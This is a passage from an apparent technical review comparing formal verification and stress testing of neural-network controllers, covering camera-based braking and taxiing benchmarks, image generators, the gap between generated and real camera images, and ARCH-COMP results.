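In *Deterministic World Models for Verification of Closed-loop Vision-based Systems*, Geng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) argue that the latents cause much of the over-approximation. A verifier has to account for every latent value at every step, and in a GAN those values don't correspond to particular conditions. Their deterministic world model has no latents and generates exactly one image for each state. Its training also penalises generated images that make the controller act differently than it would on the original image.

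A revised version of the paper, *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, compares this model with a GAN on four tasks, using the same verifier and starting states. The tasks were braking and three standard control problems (balancing a pole, driving a weak car uphill and swinging up a pendulum), and did not include taxiing. The reachable tubes (all states that the loop can enter from the start onwards) were 2.0 to 637 times smaller with the deterministic model than with the GAN. The size of this reduction also depends on how far the GAN's latents may vary.

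The images remain hard to analyse even without the latents. On the three control problems, Geng and colleagues attribute 67% to 75% of the remaining over-approximation to the generator and controller, and the rest to the equations of motion. The generator and controller's share grows with the size of the starting region. It was 36% to 46% for regions 1% as wide as the full starting set, and 83% to 96% for regions 10% as wide.

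Smaller regions therefore help, but halving a region along all four state variables of the pole-balancing task produces 16 new ones. Geng and colleagues split one variable at a time, choosing the one that makes the controller's later actions diverge most. After 800 seconds, this left 8% of the starting set unresolved, compared with 22% when they split every variable. A rule that considered only the controller's current action left 86% unresolved. It never split the cart's velocity, because a single image doesn't show how fast the cart is moving.

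However, the proof no longer covers any variation in the scene. In the taxiing task, aircraft with the same position and heading can be next to a painted dash or a gap, and the gaps were the weak point in the 2020 stress test. A deterministic generator would have to draw one of these views, or a blend of both, so a proof could miss that weakness.

Adding the distance along the runway as a third state variable would solve this problem. If that distance were divided into 128 intervals, the grid would grow from 16,384 cells to about 2.1 million. Light and weather would each need another variable. These variables would serve the same purpose as the physical latents of Akinwande and colleagues, who criticise the deterministic model because it leaves a verifier no variation to bound.

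### The gap between the generator and the real camera

A proof about generated images applies to a real aircraft only if the generator covers what the camera records. Ma, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees*, state a precise condition for this. For every state s and every condition of the environment ω, there must be some latent z with

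‖h(s, ω) − G(s, z)‖ ≤ ε

The real image is h(s, ω). Every real image lies within a distance ε of some image that the generator can produce for the same state.

If every real camera image is within ε of a generated one, a proof can be extended to the real camera by checking all images within ε of each generated image. Suppose the computed set contains every state that the real aircraft could be in now. The verifier has then already checked the real camera image and the resulting steering angle, so the next computed set contains the aircraft's next state. Since the first set contains the starting state, all later sets contain the real aircraft's state too, provided that the equations of motion are right.

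Ma and colleagues apply this to a sample of starting states instead of a full grid. If N is the sample size and V is the number of starts that the verifier proves safe, the true share of safe starts is, with confidence 1 − δ, at least

V/N − √(log(2/δ) / 2N)

If all 2,000 starts sampled in the paper were safe, that would show with 95% confidence that at least 97% of possible starts are safe. The guarantee is statistical for the starting state but still covers the worst image at every step.

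All of this depends on ε, and Ma and colleagues don't report a value for it. They write that the condition requires enough training data and a sufficiently rich generator with enough latents, but we can meet those requirements without knowing how large ε is. In one experiment, they fine-tuned a generator on 400 hand-labelled images from a real model car. This brings the generator's images closer to a physical camera's, but doesn't show how close they are.

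Measuring ε is difficult because the condition covers every image the camera could record, while a tester has only a sample. If 1,000 new images all lie within ε of a generated one, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence that at most about 0.3% of images recorded under the same conditions lie further away. If the images in a run were independent, up to 11% of 40-image runs would still include at least one outside the bound. A shadow or a crossing runway that is missing from the sample could put every image that shows it outside the bound. The tester also needs to know the aircraft's exact state for each image, but measurements of a real aircraft's position have errors.

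The true ε may also be too large for a useful proof. Even the best taxiing generator's typical pixel error is larger than the pixel changes that drove the aircraft off the runway in the 2020 stress test. A proof that allowed an ε of that size in every pixel would have to cover similar disturbances, so it would probably fail. The comparison is rough because the error wasn't measured against the closest generated image.

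The cell-based proof uses the images only to find the range of steering angles in each cell, so a difference in pixels matters only if it pushes the steering outside that range. In the worked example, a real image could look unlike any generated one and the proof would still hold, as long as the controller steered between −5° and −3°. A tester can check this on recorded images, much as researchers check whether a network meets a perception contract. The check covers only a sample of images, but it measures something that affects the aircraft. Loose bounds are an advantage here because they leave more room for the real camera to differ from the generator. Composition and unrolling remove some of that room.

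The first version of the paper by Geng and colleagues compares whole runs instead of images. From each starting state in a sample, they ran the loop once with the original camera and once with the world model, and recorded the largest difference between the two runs at any moment. They then used conformal prediction, a statistical method, to find a margin that has at least a 95% probability of covering this difference for a new starting state. Enlarging the computed sets by this margin gives a guarantee for the original system. In these tests, though, the original camera was a simulator's renderer.

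The margin can make the proof much weaker. On pole balancing, the method's recall, apparently the share of successful starting cells that it could verify, fell from 85% to 13%. It fell from 93% to 65% on the pendulum and from 96% to 94% on the hill-climbing car. The 95% also applies to a randomly chosen start, so the runs that exceed the margin could all come from the same part of the starting set. The revised version omits this step and lists the transfer to the real system as future work.

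## Testing and proof compared on the same controllers

A search may miss a failure that exists, and a proof may fail only because the over-approximation was too loose. Researchers have to apply both methods to the same controller to find out how often each happens. Two teams have done this on the braking benchmark, and their combined results determine whether each of its 10,000 cells contains a failure.

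### The braking benchmark

A car approaches a stopped vehicle. Its state consists of the distance d to that vehicle, up to 60 m, and its own speed v, up to 30 m/s. Twenty times a second, a perception network estimates the distance from an image of 32 by 32 pixels. A reinforcement learning policy then turns the estimate and the true speed into a braking command u between 0 and 1. With the constants that Akinwande and colleagues read from the released model, each step of the motion is

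d ← d − 0.05v
v ← v − 0.05(2.53 + 5.40u)

A run fails if d reaches zero before v does. The car loses 2.53 m/s every second even when u = 0, so any run ends in a stop or a collision within 11.9 seconds.

Cai and colleagues divided the state space into 100 by 100 cells, each 0.6 m by 0.3 m/s, and replaced the camera with a GAN that generates greyscale images. They simulated 5,000 runs from random points in each cell, or 50 million runs. In 3,463 cells, at least one run ended in a collision. They then tried to prove the other cells safe with three-step unrolling and succeeded for 2,669. The results for the remaining 3,868 cells were inconclusive.

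Most of the unsafe cells would be unsafe under any controller. Full braking slows the car at 7.93 m/s², and the equations imply that about 3,310 cells contain a state from which even full braking from the first moment can't prevent a collision. A better controller could have avoided every collision only in the remaining 150 or so unsafe cells.

### Settling the inconclusive cells

Akinwande and colleagues analysed the same controller with the same generator in September 2026. Their procedure applies cheap methods first:

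1. **Sampling:** simulate 5,000 random combinations of starting state and latents in each cell, followed by a more targeted search. Recompute any collision with higher numerical precision, and mark the cell unsafe if the collision is confirmed.
2. **Forward analysis:** for each remaining cell, compute a set that contains every state the car could be in after one step, two steps and so on. The cell is safe if the highest possible speed falls to zero while the lowest possible distance is still positive. If the bounds are too loose, tune them or split the cell into smaller ones (up to 36 for most cells, but 144 for three cells of the grey version).
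3. **Symbolic analysis:** unroll several steps and bound them together.
4. **Backward analysis:** carry the forward calculation to an intermediate step. Then work backwards from a collision to find the states that could still lead to one, and show that the forward set contains none of them.

The table shows how many cells each stage settled. The colour version uses a different generator and perception network, described below. A GPU-hour is one hour of work by one graphics processor.

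| | Grey version | Colour version |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe, found by sampling | 3,464 | 3,498 |
| Safe, by forward analysis | 2,208 | 305 |
| Safe, after tuning bounds or splitting cells | 551 | 156 |
| Safe, by symbolic analysis | 3 | 0 |
| Safe, by backward analysis | 3,774 | 4,216 |
| Unresolved | 0 | 1,825 |
| Cost in GPU-hours | 1,043 | 550 |

On the grey version, the procedure proved 6,536 cells safe and left none undecided. Cai and colleagues' simulations had found no collision in 6,537 cells, so exactly one of those cells was unsafe, and sampling found that failure too. The proofs uncovered no new failures, but they ruled out failures in thousands of cells where simulation could not. After 5,000 safe runs from a cell, a tester can conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 0.06% of such runs would end in a collision.

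One missed cell in 6,537 is not a general error rate for simulation, because random simulation was unusually well suited to this task. Whether the car can stop depends mainly on its starting speed and distance, so failures fill a large, connected part of the state space. In the taxiing stress test, by contrast, the aircraft stayed near the centreline under randomly sampled pixel changes but left the runway under changes chosen by a network verifier.

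The proofs took about 16 minutes each for the 3,868 cells that the earlier method had left inconclusive (about 1,030 GPU-hours), and about 13 seconds each for the 2,669 cells already proved safe. Akinwande and colleagues compare their total with 374 GPU-hours for the earlier method, but Cai and colleagues report that figure for a controller that receives ten images per second, which is easier to verify. The GPU time for Cai and colleagues' result at 20 images per second is therefore unknown.

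Symbolic analysis decided only three cells, although unrolling was the main tool in the earlier study. Akinwande and colleagues haven't worked out why. They also don't claim their results are safe from rounding errors in the software that computes the bounds, so "proof" is used slightly loosely here.

### Two state variables and almost no variation in the images

The complete result covers very little variation in the camera images. Cai and colleagues trained the grey generator with four latents drawn from a standard Gaussian, but both teams limited each latent to between −0.01 and 0.01. A random draw falls inside all four limits about four times in a billion, so the proof may cover little more than one picture for each distance. It is still a proof about a camera-based controller, but it covers almost no changes in light or weather.

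The task also has only two state variables. If the stopped vehicle could move, its speed would be a third variable. Dividing that speed into 100 intervals would produce a million cells, and at the same average time per cell, the calculation would take one graphics processor about 12 years. Cai and colleagues warn that verification time could grow exponentially beyond two dimensions.

### Fewer images, easier proofs

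Cai and colleagues also reduced the number of images per second. This should make the controller slightly worse, because it reacts less often, but the method also rounds its sets up to whole cells fewer times.

| Images per second | Unsafe in simulation | Proved safe, 1 step unrolled | Proved safe, 2 steps | Proved safe, 3 steps | Inconclusive after 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3,463 | 0 | 384 | 2,669 | 38.7% |
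| 10 | 3,521 | 390 | 2,892 | 5,739 | 7.4% |
| 5 | 3,617 | 2,859 | 5,883 | 6,035 | 3.5% |

(One table in the appendix to their paper swaps the labels for 5 and 20 images per second. The figures here follow the main text.)

The number of cells the method proves safe depends almost entirely on how much time passes between roundings. When 0.1 seconds pass, it proves 384 cells safe with two steps at 20 images per second and 390 with one step at 10 images per second. When 0.2 seconds pass, it proves 2,892 or 2,859 safe.

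The size of the cells explains why. Suppose a car is moving at up to 0.3 m/s and the controller doesn't brake. In 0.05 seconds the car slows by 0.13 m/s, to at most 0.17 m/s. Rounding up to a whole cell restores the upper limit to 0.3 m/s, as if the car had not slowed. As in the taxiing proof, rounding can also move the car forward by a whole cell, here 60 cm, at every step. Repeated often enough, this produces a collision in the calculation even if the real car starts 60 m away and has almost stopped. After three steps, the car has slowed by 0.38 m/s, more than the height of a cell, so rounding can no longer cancel the whole change.

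An undecided cell is not evidence of danger. At 20 images per second, the fewest cells led to a collision, but the method left the most cells undecided, and all but one of those turned out to be safe.

The small increase in unsafe cells may not come from worse control. The equations calculate the car's position from its speed at the start of each time step, so a longer step makes the car travel further before it stops. If Cai and colleagues lengthened the time step along with the interval between images, this effect alone would add about 60 unsafe cells at 10 images per second and 190 at five, compared with increases of 58 and 154 in the simulations.

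An engineer might be tempted to slow a controller down to get a proof. The proof would then apply only to the slower controller.

### Colour images and attention

The colour version covers a wider range of images. Akinwande and colleagues replaced the GAN with their world model, which varies the sun's altitude from 0° to 90°. They settled 8,175 of the 10,000 cells, but sampling alone settled 3,498 of these by finding collisions. Of the 6,502 cells where sampling found no collision, they proved 72% safe.

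Akinwande and colleagues have not yet analysed 1,822 of the 1,825 unresolved cells, so most of the gap reflects unfinished work rather than failed proofs. Analysing them could still be slow. On the grey version, the first 80% of cells took 160 GPU-hours and the last 20% took 880. If the colour version follows the same pattern, they expect a total of about 3,600 GPU-hours.

They also had to replace the perception network. The released colour version uses attention, which lets each part of an image affect how the network processes every other part. Network verifiers cannot efficiently bound attention, so the team trained a convolutional network, which combines neighbouring pixels with small filters. To measure the difference, they spent about ten GPU-hours on each of three perception networks, starting with the same block of 100 cells.

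| Perception network | Parameters | Cells proved safe | GPU time per cell | Average distance error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 98,000 | 120 | 4.9 minutes | 0.384 m |
| Small attention network | 112,000 | 55 | 10.8 minutes | 0.383 m |
| Attention network of the released size | 1.73 million | 10 | 58 minutes | 0.166 m |

Analyzing each cell took about 12 times as much computation for the large network, which was the most accurate, as for the convolutional one. The true gap may be larger, because the analysis started with the cells where the car had the most room to stop. It covered only the first ten of these for the large network, but it finished the block for the convolutional network and went on to others.

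Proof is still possible when a controller uses attention. Cai and colleagues had already analysed an attention-based controller with a colour GAN at ten images per second. They found 3,517 unsafe cells, proved 5,707 safe and left 7.8% undecided. This took 3,609 hours of computing, nearly ten times as long as the convolutional version at the same rate. At 20 images per second, the same GAN produces a problem too large to fit in the memory of the graphics processor that Akinwande and colleagues used.

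### The taxiing stress test and the taxiing proof

The two main taxiing studies seem to disagree. Julian and colleagues drove the aircraft off the runway from a start near the centreline. Katz and colleagues studied what they describe as the same controller and proved that an aircraft starting there stays on the runway. The table compares what each study assumed.

| | Stress test | Proof |
|---|---|---|
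| Perception network | 8-by-16-pixel input, 32 ReLUs | apparently the same |
| Steering law | rudder command 0.015p̂ + 0.008θ̂ | steering angle −0.74p̂ − 0.44θ̂ |
| Steering updates | once a second | once a second, according to later papers |
| Motion | X-Plane's aircraft model | two equations with constant speed |
| Images | X-Plane images with every pixel changed by up to δ | everything the generator can draw, with no added pixel changes |
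| Starting states | one point near the centreline for tree search | every cell of the grid |
| Result | leaves the runway at δ = 0.028 and above | stays on the runway from most starts |

The two results are compatible because they concern different images. The stress test used a verifier to select the pixel changes that would do the most harm, and the generator probably can't produce the resulting images. The results would contradict each other only if a run failed under the same steering law and equations of motion, and the generator could produce every image in that run.

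The steering law in the stress test weights position 1.9 times as heavily as heading, and the one in the proof weights it 1.7 times as heavily. The two laws would have a similar effect if a rudder command of 1 turned the front wheel by about 50°, but neither study gives this conversion. The frame rate is also uncertain because Katz et al. do not give their time step, though Cai et al. and Akinwande et al. both say the controller updates the steering once a second.

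Each study also leaves a gap that the other doesn't fill. The stress test can't rule out failures when δ is 0.027 or less, and the proof allows no pixel changes. Nobody has shown whether the aircraft is safe under small changes such as 0.01. Katz and colleagues criticise the stress test for covering only noise and leaving out lighting and skid marks, but their generator doesn't cover other weather or times of day either.

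To compare the methods directly, researchers could run the stress test in the loop used for the proof, with its generated images, steering law and equations. They could then add pixel changes and increase δ, recording the value at which the proof stops working and the value at which the search first finds a failure. Between those values, neither method would show whether the controller can fail. Katz and colleagues list combining generated images with pixel noise as future work.

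### Controllers that read the state directly

Proofs have advanced much further for controllers that receive the state as a few numbers, because these proofs need no image generator. ARCH-COMP is an annual event where research teams run their verification tools on shared problems. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the results of four tools on 12 problems with neural-network controllers, some of which come in several versions, for a total of 23 cases. At least one tool proved the requirement in 14 cases, and at least one found a counterexample in seven. Two cases remain unresolved for the full set of starting states.

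The tools usually look for a counterexample first. One of them, CORA, simulates random runs and attempts a proof only if none fails. If a run fails, CORA recomputes it with guaranteed bounds to make sure numerical error didn't cause the failure.

The table shows some of the results. The times run from the fastest successful tool to the slowest.

| Problem | State variables | Outcome | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
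| Aeroplane | 12 | counterexample | 2–7 s |
| Double pendulum, "more robust" controller | 4 | counterexample | 0.4–6 s |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" controller | 4 | proof by two tools | 67–825 s |
| Cruise control | 6 | proof by four tools | 0.1–3 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | proof by two tools | 33–3,466 s |
| Robot navigation, ordinary training | 4 | proof by two tools | 135–412 s |
| Robot navigation, robust training | 4 | proof by four tools | 2–33 s |
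| Pole on a cart | 4 | proof for a smaller set of starts | 227 s |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | open | – |

Every counterexample took less than seven seconds, while some proofs took many minutes. But the failures were easy to find. The aeroplane and the "more robust" pendulum controller both failed from a corner of the starting set, where every uncertain variable has its highest value. Such corners are worth trying before any elaborate search. (The two pendulum controllers face different requirements, so their results don't show that the "less robust" one is safer.)

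A proof for a smaller starting set can cover very little of the original one. For the pole on a cart, CORA reduced the range of each of the four variables to 40%, which leaves 2.6% of the original volume. JuliaReach, another tool, could not prove the quadrotor safe from the full starting set. It succeeded after reducing six ranges to 1% each, which leaves a trillionth of the volume.

The pole on a cart is hard for the same reason as the braking benchmark. The cart's controller acts 50 times a second for ten seconds, and Sasaki and colleagues suggest that this high frequency makes the computed sets larger. They say the docking problem is difficult because its speed limit is nonlinear and depends on the distance to the other spacecraft. The starting set probably adds to the difficulty, because the fastest start is only about 0.007 m/s below the limit. The proof in JuliaReach succeeded with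 half the range of starting speeds.

Training can make a controller easier to verify. The second navigation controller was trained robustly, on whole sets of possible states instead of single points. CORA verified it in 2.3 seconds, compared with 412 seconds for the ordinary version, which JuliaReach could not verify at all. JuliaReach could verify the robustly trained version.

Some of these results show the same apparent conflict as the taxiing studies. In one problem, a collision-avoidance system tells a pilot to climb or descend, and the pilot chooses how hard to accelerate within given limits. When the aircraft starts with a vertical speed of −22.5 ft/s, two tools prove that it avoids a near collision if the pilot always chooses the middle acceleration. If the pilot always chooses the acceleration that brings the two aircraft closer together, the same tools find a near collision. Both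 results are correct, but neither covers a pilot who switches between these accelerations.

Timing assumptions can have the same effect. Three tools proved that a controller brings a pendulum within its limits in time. A fourth, immrax, found a failure because it models the controller as acting continuously, while the others update its output 20 times a second.

Sasaki and colleagues report that the returning tools settled essentially the same cases as a year earlier, on the same 12 problems (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025, *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*). Several proofs became faster. The controllers are still small, with at most five hidden layers, a thousand neurons and 12 inputs. They handle more state variables than the camera-based examples, but most of these proofs start from a single small region, whereas the braking result covers the whole range of speeds and distances.

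### What each method needs and returns

| Method | What it needs | What it returns | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network verifier on one image | the network's weights and a limit on pixel changes | a proof or counterexample for one output | whether the vehicle fails |
| Random simulation | a simulator and a distribution of starts and disturbances | a failure rate, or an upper limit if no run fails | that no failure exists |
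| Adaptive stress testing (AST) | a simulator, a disturbance model and usually a measure of how close a run came to failure | a failing run with a high likelihood under the model | how often failures happen, or that no likelier one exists |
| Importance sampling | a simulator, a disturbance model and a proposal that covers the failures | an estimated failure probability | failures that the proposal misses |
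| Falsification or fuzzing | a simulator and a score to guide the search | failing runs, likely or not | the risk in normal use, or safety when the search finds nothing |
| Reachable tube from rendered images | an image at every grid point, equations of motion and few state variables | an approximate map of unsafe starts | safety between grid points or under different light |
| Perception contract | the control law, equations of motion and a set of allowed perception errors | a proof that holds while the errors stay in that set | that the real network's errors always do |
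| Proof with an image generator | the weights of the controller and generator, equations of motion and few state variables | cells that are safe for every generated image | danger in inconclusive cells, or safety with a real camera |
| Sampling combined with proof | everything a proof with a generator needs, plus more computing time | safe cells, and unsafe cells with a failing run for each | safety with a real camera, or how likely the failures are |
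| Proof for a controller that reads the state | the controller's weights, equations of motion and a set of starts | a proof for every start in the set | safety when the state readings are wrong, unless the proof includes such errors |
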